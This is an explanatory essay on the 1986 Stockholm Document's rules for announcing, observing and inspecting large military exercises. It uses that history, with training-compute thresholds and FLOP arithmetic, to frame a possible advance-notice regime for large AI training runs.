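# Announcing large AI training runs in advance, on the pattern of the 1986 Stockholm Document

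## Military exercises, training runs and the terms needed to compare them

In September 1986 thirty-five states (the United States, Canada, the Soviet Union and every other European country except Albania) adopted the Stockholm Document, a set of rules for notifying one another of large military exercises in advance. Diplomats call such rules confidence- and security-building measures (CSBMs), which are agreed steps that let rivals see that military activity is not preparation for attack. CSBMs of this kind require states to share dates, places and numbers and to accept visits, but not to reduce their armies.

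An AI equivalent of the Stockholm Document would have companies or governments announce their largest training runs, the computations that produce AI models, some weeks before starting them. Nobody seems to have published a proposal that adapts the Stockholm rules to AI clause by clause, though several laws and plans already serve part of the same purpose.

### Why large exercises alarmed the neighbours

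During the Cold War, NATO and the Soviet-led Warsaw Pact faced each other across a divided Germany and trained there constantly. Most years the United States practised reinforcing Europe in an exercise named REFORGER. Soldiers flew in, drew weapons and ammunition from stores already in place, and moved up to the areas they would hold in a war. *Constraining Ground Force Exercises of NATO and the Warsaw Pact* (Blackwill and Legro, 1989) reports that 35,000 troops crossed the Atlantic this way in 1987 and joined a field manoeuvre of 78,000.

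An army preparing to attack calls up reservists, stockpiles fuel and moves divisions towards the frontier, much as it would for a large exercise. Blackwill and Legro describe exercises as a standard cover for massing men and materiel, and their main example is Czechoslovakia in 1968. Before the Soviet invasion, Warsaw Pact manoeuvres concentrated forces in and around the country. In a logistics exercise named NEMAN, the Soviet Union called up reservists, took over civilian resources and deployed troops across Poland with the supplies to sustain them. In 1980–81 it held large exercises around Poland to put pressure on a country in political turmoil, but did not invade. *Not so quiet on the western front*, published by the European Leadership Network in September 2025, points out that major exercises also preceded Russia's interventions in Georgia in 2008 and in Ukraine in 2014 and 2022.

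Blackwill and Legro argue that the more troops and supplies gather in one place, the harder it is for intelligence analysts to tell an exercise from preparations for an attack. A government that waits to find out may lose the days it needs to mobilise, but if it mobilises, it gives the other side reason to be afraid, and the two can push each other into a war neither had planned. Some historians explain the outbreak of war in 1914 this way, though others disagree.

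Eastern commanders had the same fear about NATO. Western officials found this hard to believe, because they assumed Moscow knew their plans were defensive. Some Western services had apparently left known Eastern spies in place so that Moscow could confirm this. *Military Exercises and the Dangers of Misunderstandings* (Heuser, 2016) describes how badly that assumption failed in November 1983, when NATO staffs held Able Archer, a yearly rehearsal of the procedures for releasing nuclear weapons. Some Soviet commanders wondered whether it disguised a real strike, and parts of the Warsaw Pact's forces went on alert, even though East German military intelligence was reporting a routine exercise. London and Washington began to take the Soviet fear seriously only from March 1984. A rule based on troop numbers would have missed Able Archer, because it was a small exercise for headquarters staff.

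### How notice is supposed to work

The reasoning behind advance notice runs in steps:

1. Each state announces its large exercises some weeks ahead, with the place, dates, size and purpose.
2. Its neighbours compare the announcement with what their own satellites and attachés pick up. If the two agree, nobody needs to respond.
3. After a few years of this, announced exercises become the normal background.
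4. A concentration of troops that nobody announced now stands out, and so does an announced exercise that outgrows its stated numbers or overruns its dates. A movement that used to be ambiguous has become a warning.
5. A state that really is planning an attack has to choose between announcing its preparations, which invites scrutiny, and hiding them, which sets off the alarm if anyone notices.

The arms-control analyst Richard Darilek calls the attacker's position in the last step a "double bind", but in his account (Darilek 1998, *East–West Confidence-Building*) the bind depends on visits as well as announcements. An attacker who follows the rules risks discovery by observers and inspectors, and one who turns them away warns the defender by doing so. With announcements alone, the defender can check them only against its own intelligence.

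Decent evidence supports the fourth step. Hughes (2021), in *Undermining a measure of confidence*, studied NATO's reactions to Soviet and Russian exercises between 1980 and 2017 and found that apparent breaches of the notification rules worried the alliance more than the size or make-up of the forces did. Hughes describes the rules as a "tripwire", meaning that NATO read a breach as a sign of bad intent. The study covers one alliance's perceptions and does not settle whether such a warning would have come early enough to help against an actual attack on NATO, which never happened.

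Critics of the early measures worried instead about false confidence. A state could announce an exercise, perhaps even invite foreign officers to watch it, and then attack. The announcement would have given the neighbours an innocent explanation for the troops on the border just when they should have been alarmed. Darilek concedes that the first generation of measures offered no protection against this.

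### The Helsinki rule of 1975

That first generation dates from the *Helsinki Final Act*, which the same thirty-five states signed on 1 August 1975 at the Conference on Security and Co-operation in Europe (CSCE). Under it, each state would give all the others at least 21 days' notice of any major manoeuvre "exceeding a total of 25,000 troops". If a state arranged a manoeuvre at shorter notice, it was to notify the others at the earliest opportunity. The notice had to include the general purpose of the manoeuvre, the states involved, the type and strength of the forces, the area and the expected time-frame. In later agreements, an exercise large enough to fall under such a rule is called a notifiable activity.

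The rule required a state whose territory extended beyond Europe to give notice only of manoeuvres within 250 kilometres of its European frontiers, so it did not cover most of the Soviet Union.

The Final Act's rule on announcing manoeuvres was not legally binding either. Under its text, the measure rests "upon a voluntary basis". The U.S. Department of State, in its edition of the *Document of The Stockholm Conference on Confidence- and Security-Building Measures* (1986), describes the Final Act as a political commitment without legal force. NATO officials had read it the same way in a confidential paper, now public, the *Draft Study on Confidence Building Measures* (1979). They also noted that the wording was weaker for troop movements than for manoeuvres. States "will" announce manoeuvres above 25,000 troops, but they "may at their own discretion" announce major troop movements, and by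 early 1979 no state had announced one. Inviting foreign observers was voluntary, and there was no right of inspection.

States followed the voluntary rule quite well at first. By the NATO study's count, the Western allies had announced all thirteen of their manoeuvres above the notification threshold and the Warsaw Pact all nine of its own. Openness beyond the required notice varied more. Hungary chose to announce two smaller exercises in 1976, one a day ahead and the other on the day itself, while observers at Warsaw Pact manoeuvres often got a few hours of viewing and a staged demonstration. The Soviet Union then ignored the notification requirement during the Polish crisis of 1980–81, as Blackwill and Legro record. It dropped the rule when it wanted its exercises to intimidate. If Hughes is right, even that lapse gave NATO information, because NATO took lapses as evidence of intent, but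 this did not help the Poles.

Wolfgang Richter, a retired German colonel, writes in an article for the OSCE, the CSCE's successor, that states announced 72 large manoeuvres from 1975 to 1986 and that observers attended 47 of them under tight restrictions. The Stockholm Document then lowered the threshold for announcing manoeuvres to 13,000 troops or 300 tanks and doubled the notice period to 42 days.

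### What a training run is

An AI model consists of a very large set of numbers, called parameters, in a fixed arrangement. Training sets their values. The computer feeds the model a batch of data, measures how far its output is from the desired output, adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this an enormous number of times. A training run is the continuous computation that sets or changes a model's parameters.

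Developers train AI models in stages. Pre-training is the first large run. It uses general data, such as text from the internet, and gives the model most of its broad knowledge. Post-training comes later and shapes the model's skills and behaviour. It includes fine-tuning on selected examples and reinforcement learning, in which the model tries answers and the training process strengthens the behaviour that led to high-scoring ones.

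The division of computation between training stages matters a good deal for a notification rule. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) puts fine-tuning at about 1% of pre-training computation in the usual case and about 14% in the largest case they knew of, apart from one small robotics model. They also cite estimates that post-training can improve a model as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training computation would. The 1% figure dates from 2024, which is old for this field, and nothing about fine-tuning limits it to that share. A developer that spends heavily on reinforcement learning may do some of its most important training after the first large run has ended.

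Sources therefore disagree about which computation to count. Cumulative compute is all the computation used across every stage of a model's training. The preamble to the European Union's AI Act uses this measure and includes fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data. Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training, for three reasons. First, scaling laws, the statistical relationships between computation and performance, describe pre-training. Second, the other stages use little computation. Third, other companies repeatedly fine-tune the same model, so someone would have to keep updating the total. The second reason seems the most likely to change.

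Advance notice makes it even harder to choose which stages of training to count. If only pre-training counts, a developer can begin a very large reinforcement-learning run without notifying anyone. If all stages count, a model may cross the notification threshold midway through post-training, on a date the developer had not planned when training began.

### Counting a run in FLOP

Military exercises are measured in troops or tanks, and AI training runs in floating-point operations, or FLOP. One FLOP is a single arithmetic operation, such as adding or multiplying two numbers with fractional parts. FLOP measures an amount of work and is easy to confuse with FLOP per second, which measures a machine's speed. Heim and Koessler give the example of one Nvidia A100 chip, which can perform 312 trillion operations per second. At full speed for a week, it completes about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP.

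The number of operations used in training is a proxy for what people care about, the finished model's abilities. Heim and Koessler defend it on practical grounds. More computation generally yields a more capable model, the developer can estimate the figure before training starts, and an outsider, such as the company renting out the chips, can check it without learning the model's design. A rule about advance notice needs a measure that is available before training, because nobody can test a model that does not exist yet.

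They advise using a compute threshold, an amount of training computation above which a duty applies, only as a first filter, because some models trained with little computation may be dangerous and some trained with a great deal may be harmless. Better algorithms also reduce the computation needed for any given ability, so a fixed threshold gradually stops indicating the same level of ability. When they wrote, the computation used in the largest runs was growing about fourfold a year, so a fixed threshold also caught more and more of them. The AI Act sets a threshold of 10^25 FLOP. An American executive order of 2023, since revoked, set one at 10^26.

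The arithmetic is simple:

total FLOP = number of chips × peak FLOP per second of each chip × utilisation × seconds of running time

Utilisation is the share of their peak speed that chips achieve in practice. It is always well below 100% in a large cluster, because chips wait for data from memory and from one another, and some break down. The A100 example assumes 100% utilisation; at 40%, the chip would complete about 7.5 × 10^19 FLOP in the week.

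Take as an example a cluster of 100,000 chips, each with a peak of 10^15 FLOP per second, at 40% utilisation. It performs

100,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 = 4 × 10^19 FLOP per second.

Dividing a threshold by that speed gives the time the cluster needs to reach it.

| Running time | Total computation |
|---|---|
| 250,000 seconds (2.9 days) | 10^25 FLOP |
| 2.5 million seconds (29 days) | 10^26 FLOP |
| 7.8 million seconds (90 days) | 3.1 × 10^26 FLOP |

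So for this cluster, the tenfold gap between the European and American thresholds is the difference between about three days and a month. These times also depend on utilisation. If it is 30% instead of 40%, the cluster reaches 10^26 after about 39 days. A developer can therefore say when a run will start but can only estimate when it will cross a threshold.

### Which fear a notice would address

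Like a division on the move, a large computing cluster can be hard for outsiders to interpret. They can see the buildings and the power lines, but the same chips can train a new model or answer customers' questions with an old one. The comparison is weaker for the threat that neighbours fear. A military exercise was harmless in itself, and they feared the attack it might conceal, whereas a rival may fear the very model that a training run produces. Announcing the run in advance does not make that model less capable.

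Zdzisław Lachowski's 2004 study for SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, quotes a definition of confidence-building as "the communication of credible evidence of the absence of feared threats". Under this definition, anyone designing a notice must first name the threat. *Building Confidence and Security in Europe* (Ben-Horin, Darilek and colleagues, 1986) did this for the military case by separating political intimidation, misunderstanding and surprise attack, which cannot all be addressed by the same measure. A government watching a foreign AI developer might fear that a secret run is already under way, mistake an ordinary expansion for an attempt to get decisively ahead, or fear what the next model will be able to do. Anyone designing an announcement would need to work out which of these fears it would calm.

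## What the Stockholm Document of 1986 required

The Stockholm Document has 104 numbered paragraphs. Paragraphs 9 to 27 restate general principles, chiefly the duty not to threaten or use force. Paragraphs 29 to 98 contain the practical measures, which cover announcements, observers, yearly calendars, limits on very large exercises, and inspections.

The measures applied to all of Europe as far east as the Ural Mountains. The Final Act's rule had reached only 250 kilometres into Soviet territory. In September 1981, during the Polish crisis, the Soviet Union held ZAPAD-81, an exercise of about 100,000 troops, without announcing it. When the United States protested, Soviet officials replied that the exercise lay outside the 250-kilometre strip. Robert Barry, the chief American negotiator at Stockholm, gives this account in written answers printed with the record of a congressional hearing,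 the Commission on Security and Cooperation in Europe's *Stockholm Meeting of the Conference on Confidence- and Security-Building Measures* (1986). The new zone removed the 250-kilometre excuse. It excluded American and Canadian territory, but the rules applied to the forces both countries kept in Europe.

### How the two sides reached agreement

The conference opened in January 1984, a few weeks after Soviet negotiators walked out of talks on nuclear missiles. Within days NATO proposed 45 days' notice of exercises, yearly forecasts, observers and on-site inspection. The Warsaw Pact preferred declarations, such as a promise not to use nuclear weapons first and a treaty on the non-use of force. According to the U.S. Department of State, the two sides spent the first eighteen months arguing over which kind of agreement to write.

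Inspection was the hardest point to agree on. Kosaka (2026) notes in *From Confidence-Building Measures to Arms Control and Disarmament in the Helsinki Process* that Moscow had for decades regarded it as a form of espionage. The Americans would not sign without it. In the early summer of 1986 the British and West German governments drafted a compromise for NATO, but they did not expect the Soviet Union to accept inspection. The West German draft offered stronger rules for observers instead.

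In *Overcoming the Second Cold War*, the historian Hirofumi Kosaka describes how the Soviet Union came to accept inspection. On 26 June 1986 the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, took the unusual step of inviting his Stockholm negotiator, Oleg Grinevsky, to a Politburo meeting, where Gorbachev backed inspection against the objections of Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, the chief of the General Staff. In late August Akhromeyev himself had to travel to Stockholm and announce that the Soviet Union accepted it. Hotta (2021), in *Resurgence of the Stockholm Conference*, credits Gorbachev, the new foreign minister Eduard Shevardnadze and the negotiator in Stockholm with overcoming opposition from the army and the KGB, and finds that the Chernobyl accident that April was not decisive. Lundin (2019), a former Swedish diplomat who worked on disarmament at the time, recalls in the policy brief *Lessons Learned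 from the Process towards CSBMs and Disarmament in Europe* that the military in several countries strongly resisted the idea.

Once Moscow had accepted inspection, the remaining disputes were mostly about numbers, and the two sides could settle them by agreeing on figures in between. The bargaining positions below, as reported by Kosaka, the State Department and the Los Angeles Times' *Tough Security Issues Remain, but Optimism Marks Last Days of Stockholm Talks*, date from different stages of the talks.

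| Issue | NATO | Warsaw Pact | Final text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice period | 45 days | 30 days | 42 days |
| Troops that trigger notice | 6,000 | 20,000 | 13,000 |
| Troops that trigger observers | 6,000 | 18,000 | 17,000 |
| Inspections each state must accept per year | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| Aircraft for inspections | from a neutral state | from the inspected state | "by mutual agreement" |

The delegates reached the final numbers by bargaining, and no staff study had shown that the danger began at 13,000 troops rather than 12,000. West Germany suggested the wording on aircraft, which was deliberately vague. The delegates finished on 22 September, three days after their deadline, but they had stopped the conference clock on the evening of the 19th so that the document could carry the required date.

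### Announcing an exercise (paragraphs 29–37)

Paragraph 29 requires written notice to all the other participating states at least 42 days before a notifiable activity starts. Under paragraph 30, the state hosting the activity on its territory must give this notice, even if none of its own troops take part. Any other state whose contribution alone reaches the threshold must also give notice.

Paragraph 31 requires states to give notice of a land exercise under a single command if at any time it involves at least 13,000 troops, including support troops, or at least 300 battle tanks. In either case the forces must also be organised as a division or as at least two brigades or regiments. Barry valued this condition because it made the rule easier to verify. Outsiders can probably recognise a division in the field more easily than they can count 13,000 soldiers.

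Amphibious landings and parachute drops have a much lower threshold of 3,000 troops. Norway had insisted on a rule for landings because its Arctic north lies close to the large Soviet forces on the Kola Peninsula. The 13,000-troop and 300-tank thresholds also apply to forces that arrive from outside the zone or gather at one place inside it, whether or not an exercise follows. They therefore cover the American reinforcements who flew to Europe for REFORGER, as well as troop build-ups without an exercise, which the Final Act did not require states to announce.

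Air and naval activity requires notice only as part of a larger military activity. If a state expects aircraft to fly 200 or more sorties during a land exercise, its notice must include the air forces. Purely naval exercises are exempt because in January 1986 Gorbachev dropped the Soviet demand to include them. The thresholds cover only forces "in the field", so headquarters rehearsals need no notice.

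The notice follows a fixed form with four parts:

- Part A gives the name and general purpose of the activity, the states taking part, the level of command, and the start and end dates.
- Part B describes the forces. For a land exercise it lists the total number of troops and each state's share, the number and type of divisions, the tanks, the anti-tank missile launchers on armoured vehicles, the artillery and rocket launchers of 100 millimetres or more, the helicopters, and the planned aircraft sorties and their purpose.
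- Part C gives the area, with map coordinates where appropriate, and the dates, place and tactical purpose of each phase, from the first transfers to the return home.
- Part D explains any change from the annual calendar and any connection with other notifiable activities.

That is much more than the Final Act had asked for, but the West also wanted states to name their divisions, and the document requires only their number and type. Barry complained to Congress that Western governments had been naming theirs since 1975 and that the Soviet side would not agree to do the same. Without the names, a neighbour cannot easily match the announced units to the ones its intelligence services follow.

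The main exception, in paragraph 32, covers exercises that commanders call without warning the troops who take part. The state does not have to give 42 days' notice of these and instead announces them when the troops begin. An army needs surprise to test its readiness, and the West asked for this exception. But Barry named it when the Commission asked about loopholes, and Russia later used the same exception in a successor agreement for very large snap exercises.

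### Inviting observers (paragraphs 38–54)

States must invite observers from every other participant to any notifiable activity with 17,000 troops or more, or 5,000 for a landing or parachute drop (38). The number of tanks does not trigger this requirement, so an exercise that is notifiable only because of its tanks can go ahead without observers.

The English copy of the OSCE's *Document of the Stockholm Conference* (1986) on CVCE, a website of European historical documents, gives 7,000 troops, not 17,000, in paragraph 38.4. This is almost certainly a misprint. The German text, the OSCE's *Dokument der Stockholmer Konferenz* (1986), has 17,000, as do the State Department's edition and the copy printed with the congressional hearing. It would also be odd for this level to be below the 13,000 troops at which notice is required.

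The host sends the invitations together with the notice. Each state may send two observers, military or civilian, and has 21 days to reply. If a state does not accept in time, the host may assume that it will send no observers (41–44). Since the notice goes out at least 42 days ahead, the host knows whom to expect at least three weeks before the start.

The observers follow the host's programme. They may ask for changes, which the host grants "if possible" (46). Their task is to confirm that the activity "is non-threatening in character" and matches the notice, and paragraph 53 lists what the host must provide for this:

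- an opening briefing on the purpose and phases of the exercise, with a map and a daily schedule
- daily briefings on how it is developing
- a direct view of the main combat units and, "whenever possible", visits to some of them and conversations with commanders and soldiers
- transport, lodging and a means of contacting their embassies

The host does not have to show observers restricted locations or defence sites (52). It must let them stay from the moment the exercise reaches the observation threshold until it drops below that threshold for the last time (47). Two weeks before the end of the talks, the delegates were still arguing over whether observers could bring their own binoculars. Paragraph 53.2 allows this once the host has examined and approved the binoculars.

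If an exercise of any size begins without warning to the troops, the host need not invite observers unless it lasts more than 72 hours (54).

The Los Angeles Times' *Europe Security Pact Approved* reported that Western military experts expected the Warsaw Pact to announce about 80 exercises a year under these rules, 10 to 15 of them large enough for observers. On those estimates, foreign officers would see fewer than one in five of the announced exercises. For the rest, neighbours would have the notice, their own satellites and the right to demand an inspection.

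### The calendar and the limits on large exercises (paragraphs 55–62)

By 15 November each year, every state sends all the others an annual calendar of the notifiable activities it plans for the following year (55). Each entry gives the type, purpose and area of the activity, the states involved, the expected number of troops, the number and type of divisions, and the planned duration (56). It also gives a 14-day period within which the activity should begin, and the later notice gives the exact date.

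The Stockholm Document allows a state to change its plans after sending the calendar. The state reports changes to a calendar entry no later than in the 42-day notice (57). If it decides to add an exercise, it tells the other states as soon as possible (58), and it should keep such additions "as few as possible" (62).

For larger exercises the document adds what the negotiators called constraining provisions, which forbid an activity above a given size unless the state announced it by a set date. There are two such prohibitions, and a duty to inform that supports the one on the largest exercises:

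- By 15 November, a state gives preliminary information on any activity with more than 40,000 troops that it plans for the second calendar year ahead (59).
- It may not hold an activity with more than 75,000 troops unless it gave that early information (60).
- It may not hold an activity with more than 40,000 troops unless the activity is in the annual calendar (61).

The deadlines in these rules follow the calendar year, not the date of the exercise. Summaries usually describe the rules as one year's notice above 40,000 troops and two years' notice above 75,000, which is not quite right. The State Department puts it that way, and the Los Angeles Times was similarly inexact when it wrote of "at least two years' notice".

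A state planning an exercise of 80,000 troops in 1990 had to announce it by 15 November 1988. That gave neighbours 13.5 months' notice if the exercise started on 1 January 1990 and 25.5 months' notice if it started on 31 December, so "two years" was close to the maximum that the rule guaranteed. An exercise of 45,000 troops in 1990 had to appear in the calendar of 15 November 1989, which gave between 47 days' and 13.5 months' notice. For an exercise starting on 1 January, the supposed one-year rule therefore gave neighbours only five days more than the ordinary 42-day notice.

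The range also shows how long a government must wait if it suddenly wants a very large exercise. If it decides on 14 November 1988, it can send the information the next day and start on 1 January 1990. If it decides two days later, it must wait for the November 1989 deadline and cannot start until 1 January 1991, a full year later.

These waiting times guard against intimidation better than against surprise attack, since a government set on war would presumably break the rule anyway. A government that wants to frighten a neighbour in a crisis needs its troops on the border within weeks, and it cannot assemble 80,000 that quickly without openly breaking the rule.

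It is less clear how the prohibitions apply to exercises called without warning the troops involved. Paragraph 32 exempts these exercises only from the 42-day requirement. On a literal reading, a state may not call a surprise exercise of 45,000 troops unless it listed the exercise in its calendar, which it could do without telling its soldiers. A government that wanted more freedom could argue that the prohibitions cover only activities "subject to prior notification", and that an exercise announced as it begins is not one of them. But paragraph 32 calls these exercises "notifiable", which favours the literal reading.

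### Demanding an inspection (paragraphs 63–98)

Observers attend exercises that a state has announced. Inspections are for cases where one state suspects another of failing to announce an activity or of announcing it falsely. Any state that doubts another's compliance may ask to inspect a particular area of the other's territory (66, 73). It must give its reasons, but a disagreement over them may not prevent or delay the inspection (70, 72).

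A state must accept requests for inspection, but no more than three in a calendar year and no more than one from the same state (67, 68). NATO had wanted to limit the number of inspections each state could request, which would have favoured NATO, with sixteen members, over the Warsaw Pact, with seven. The Warsaw Pact obtained a limit on the number each state must accept. NATO and the neutral countries together could therefore demand at most 21 inspections a year across the whole Warsaw Pact, and only three in the European part of the Soviet Union.

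The inspected state must reply within 24 hours of the request and let the inspection team enter the country within 36 hours of it (79). The team has at most four members, who may split into two groups, and they have 48 hours from their arrival in the area (83, 84). Not counting the journey from the border to the site, an inspection ends within three and a half days of the request.

Members of the Commission asked Barry whether 36 hours was too long, given how fast Soviet troops might move into Budapest or Warsaw. He answered that the Soviet Union had needed well over 36 hours to prepare its moves in Hungary in 1956, Czechoslovakia in 1968 and Poland in 1980–81. He thought inspections would help deter such an operation but could not prevent it. Because 36 hours is also shorter than the 72 hours a surprise exercise may last without observers, a state that requests an inspection at once can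 have inspectors in the country before the 72 hours are up.

Inspectors have more freedom than observers. They choose where in the area to begin and whether to work on the ground, from the air or both (76, 78). They bring their own maps, cameras, binoculars and dictaphones (87). Officials of the inspected state accompany them throughout (77).

The exemptions are wide, however. Inspectors may not enter sensitive points where access is normally restricted, nor military installations, ships, vehicles or aircraft (74). To prevent abuse, the same paragraph requires states to keep restricted areas as few and as small as possible, and forbids them to close off ground where a notifiable activity could take place, except for particular installations.

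NATO worried that the host might supply a faulty plane or fly the team to the wrong place. The text leaves the choice of aircraft to mutual agreement, but the aircraft must give a continuous view of the ground (89), the team may depart from its flight plan to look at something (90), and one inspector may read the navigation instruments at any time (91). Barry still thought neutral aircraft would have made inspections more credible.

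Afterwards the inspecting state sends its report to all the participants (95). This helps small countries without satellites, which learn what the inspectors found without using an inspection of their own.

Opinions differ on how much the document achieved. *Accord at Stockholm*, a 1986 article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, overstates its effect in concluding that no state could now mass forces "for whatever purpose" without prompt accountability and mandatory inspection. A state had to accept only three inspections a year, so after the third a large country could mass forces somewhere else without having to admit inspectors. Lundin argues more modestly that so few inspections could do little against a surprise attack, and that their value lay in the principle, because a state that opened its territory showed that it intended to comply. President Reagan was similarly restrained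 in his statement of 22 September 1986 (Reagan Library, 1986), saying that an agreement to reduce forces would need very different inspections and that Stockholm offered a chance to gain experience.

### Politically binding, from 1 January 1987

Paragraph 101 makes the measures "politically binding". The document is not a treaty, and no court can enforce it. Barry told Congress that the term meant a solemn undertaking to comply, and that if a state broke it, the others could inspect and could suspend their own obligations in response. When asked what would stop the Soviet Union from ignoring the rules as it had in 1981, he answered "Nothing", and added that the political consequences of doing so were now more serious.

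Compliance with the Final Act had been voluntary, but the Stockholm Document says that states "will" announce exercises, invite observers and admit inspectors. In practice, this wording meant that a government could no longer claim it was free to hold an exercise without announcing it.

The system needed some temporary rules at the start, because notice of the earliest exercises would have been due before the document took effect. A state planning an exercise for 10 January 1987, for example, would have had to announce it in November 1986. An annex therefore applied the old Helsinki rule to activities that began in the first 42 days. It also moved the deadline for the first calendars to 15 December 1986, and let states hold exercises of more than 75,000 troops in 1987 if they had listed them by then.

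### Four exercises worked through the rules

Suppose a state plans four exercises, all starting on 1 September 1990. In each, the troops are organized into a divisional structure and know about the exercise in advance.

| Exercise | Notice by 21 July 1990 | Observers | Calendar of 15 November 1989 | Early information by 15 November 1988 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12,000 troops, 320 tanks | Yes, because of the tanks | No | Yes, if already planned | No |
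| 18,000 troops | Yes | Yes | Yes, if already planned | No |
| 45,000 troops | Yes | Yes | Yes, or it may not take place | Yes, if already planned |
| 80,000 troops | Yes | Yes | Yes, or it may not take place | Yes, or it may not take place |

A state that holds an exercise with 12,000 troops and 320 tanks has to announce it because of the tanks. The troops alone would not reach the threshold. If the commander left 21 of the tanks in the depot, the state would not have to announce the exercise. Even with all 320, it does not have to invite observers. Neighbours who suspect that there are really more than 17,000 troops can ask for an inspection.

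The host of an exercise with 18,000 troops must invite all 34 other participating states and may have to look after as many as 68 observers. If it thought of the exercise only in March 1990, it can still go ahead, but it must inform the other states as soon as possible and send the full notice by 21 July.

For an exercise with **45,000 troops**, a decision in March 1990 comes too late. The exercise is not in the 1990 calendar, so the state must list it by 15 November 1990 and wait until at least 1 January 1991. A decision in March 1989 would have been early enough. The state would have missed the November 1988 deadline for early information, but that duty covers only activities already planned by then, and the prohibition for this size depends only on whether the calendar lists the exercise.

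March 1989 is too late to announce an exercise of 80,000 troops. The state missed the 15 November 1988 deadline, so it may not hold the exercise at any time in 1990. If it cuts the exercise to 75,000 troops, the two-year rule no longer applies, and the state can hold it on 1 September 1990 as long as it is in the calendar.

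## How states kept and avoided the exercise rules after 1987

In the first years states mostly kept the rules. SIPRI (1989) counted 86 notices of exercises by December 1988 and reported that all thirty-five states had exchanged their calendars. Two notices came late, both in 1987 and both from countries outside the alliances, but no government complained in public. Austria announced an exercise three days before it began, and Yugoslavia gave a few weeks' notice of another.

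*Confidence- and Security-Building Measures in the New Europe* (Lachowski 2004) gives the number of notifiable exercises held each year. The last column of the table below gives the number that states had listed beforehand in their annual calendars, from SIPRI for 1987–89 and from Lachowski for 1990.

| Year | NATO | Warsaw Pact | Other states | Total held | Listed in the calendar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
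| 1987 | 21 | 25 | 2 | 48 | 47 |
| 1988 | 14 | 22 | 3 | 39 | 38 |
| 1989 | 10 | 14 | 3 | 27 | 31 |
| 1990 | 4 | 4 | 2 | 10 | 21 |

In 1987 the calendar was still a good guide. NATO members added four alert exercises that they called without warning, and Switzerland cut all three of its planned exercises to below 13,000 troops, so the total was 48 instead of the 47 listed. By 1990 the calendar had become unreliable, because states scaled back or cancelled 17 of the 21 exercises they had listed.

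Western experts had expected the Warsaw Pact to announce about 80 exercises a year. It held 25 in 1987. Either the experts had overestimated how often Eastern armies trained on this scale, or commanders had begun to keep exercises just under 13,000 troops, which meant they would not appear in the figures. The calendar for 1989 suggests that planners had the thresholds in mind. Eight of its 17 Warsaw Pact entries give a size between 13,000 and 13,500 troops, and West Germany listed its own main exercise at 39,000, just below the level at which the stricter rules began. None of this breaks a rule, and a planner who expected roughly 13,000 troops may have written down the threshold to be safe.

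### The first observers and inspectors

Foreign officers observed 35 of the 86 exercises announced in 1987 and 1988. The British defence minister Ian Stewart told Parliament that eight Warsaw Pact exercises and nine NATO ones in 1987 were large enough for observers (Hansard, 1988). In 1987, American officers watched an exercise on Soviet territory for the first time since 1978.

Some hosts did more than the rules required. Finland invited observers from every other state to an exercise of 13,000 troops in April 1988, although invitations were required only from 17,000. At a Soviet-Czechoslovak exercise that March, the hosts let observers use their own cameras and dictaphones for most of the programme, although the document guaranteed them only binoculars. The Soviet Union, Hungary, the United States and West Germany all sent notices in 1987 that they did not have to send.

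The first inspection took place in late August 1987, when an American team went to a Soviet exercise near Minsk. British inspectors visited East Germany in September. In October the Soviet Union inspected an exercise near Istanbul and another in West Germany, and East Germany carried out an inspection in November. These five inspections in 1987 were followed by thirteen in 1988. By the end of 1988, NATO and the Warsaw Pact had each carried out nine inspections, including one of an unannounced activity. The neutral states neither carried out nor received any.

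No inspecting state charged that an exercise differed from its notice. In the reports that SIPRI collected, inspectors did mention late starts, weak radios and disputes over restricted areas. A more basic difficulty they reported was that four people with two days often could not get a clear idea of how large an exercise was. Inspectors could therefore find an unannounced division, but they were less able to determine whether an exercise had 16,000 troops or 19,000.

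The quotas also mattered early, even though relations were friendly. SIPRI's list of inspections shows that the Soviet Union received British, Turkish and American teams in 1988, the last in mid-October. That filled its quota of three, so for the last eleven weeks of the year it could have refused any further request. West Germany reached its limit at the end of November.

### What happened to the very large exercises

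The only formal complaint of 1988 concerned Certain Challenge, an American exercise in West Germany. The United States had given early information on it in December 1986, estimating 60,000 to 75,000 troops. In the calendar sent the following year, the estimate was about 97,000. The exercise took place in September 1988 with 128,500 troops.

The Soviet Union and Czechoslovakia accused West Germany, as the host, of failing to give early information. The American and West German governments answered that this duty fell on the state whose own troops exceeded 40,000, which was the United States, and SIPRI's analysis supports their reading. A more serious weakness, which the complaint missed, is that the Stockholm Document requires early information to include a size but sets no limit on how far the real exercise may exceed it. Certain Challenge exceeded the top of its forecast by 71% and its calendar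 entry by 32% without breaking the letter of the rules.

A similar thing happened in the next round, when the early forecast for the American REFORGER exercise of 1989 was 50,000 to 75,000 troops and the calendar then listed 83,300. The upper end of both forecasts was exactly the level above which a state had to give early information before it could hold the exercise. A rule that sets conditions by size probably also needs a margin, such as 10% or 20%, beyond which the state must send a new notice and wait again.

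Most of the other very large exercises shrank. France, Turkey, and the United States jointly with West Germany had each forecast an exercise above 40,000 troops for 1989, but the calendar listed them at 23,000, 34,000 and 30,000. The Soviet Union gave early information on only one exercise in the first three rounds, and held it with 21,000 troops. In 1991 NATO's largest exercise, Certain Shield, had 28,400 troops instead of the planned 42,850. By then the Western side had also stopped holding exercises above 40,000 troops, though NATO had held one with 128,500 three years earlier.

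### How much of this the rules caused

The number of exercises fell by almost four-fifths from 1987 to 1990. The rules cannot explain most of this decline, because the thresholds stayed the same over that period.

States held fewer large exercises partly because of shortages of money and public impatience. West Germans had grown tired of low-flying aircraft and of manoeuvres across farmland, and in December 1988 their defence ministry announced that it would halve troop-training manoeuvres from 1990. In the East, governments in economic crisis could no longer pay for large exercises. Armies also moved some of their training into headquarters exercises with computer simulations, which need few troops in the field.

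The end of the Cold War explains much of the rest. The Warsaw Pact dissolved its military structures in March 1991. The Soviet Union had planned four notifiable exercises for that year, but it cut three to below the threshold and cancelled the fourth. Lachowski counts one to eight notifiable exercises a year in all of Europe from 1991 to 2003.

The better evidence for the rules comes from 1987 and 1988, when the two alliances still faced each other and held large exercises. In 1981 the Soviet Union had held an exercise of about 100,000 troops without properly notifying the other states. By 1987 it was sending full notices, inviting foreign officers and admitting American inspectors near Minsk. In October 1989 the British minister Archie Hamilton told Parliament that Warsaw Pact exercises had complied with the document (Hansard, 1989).

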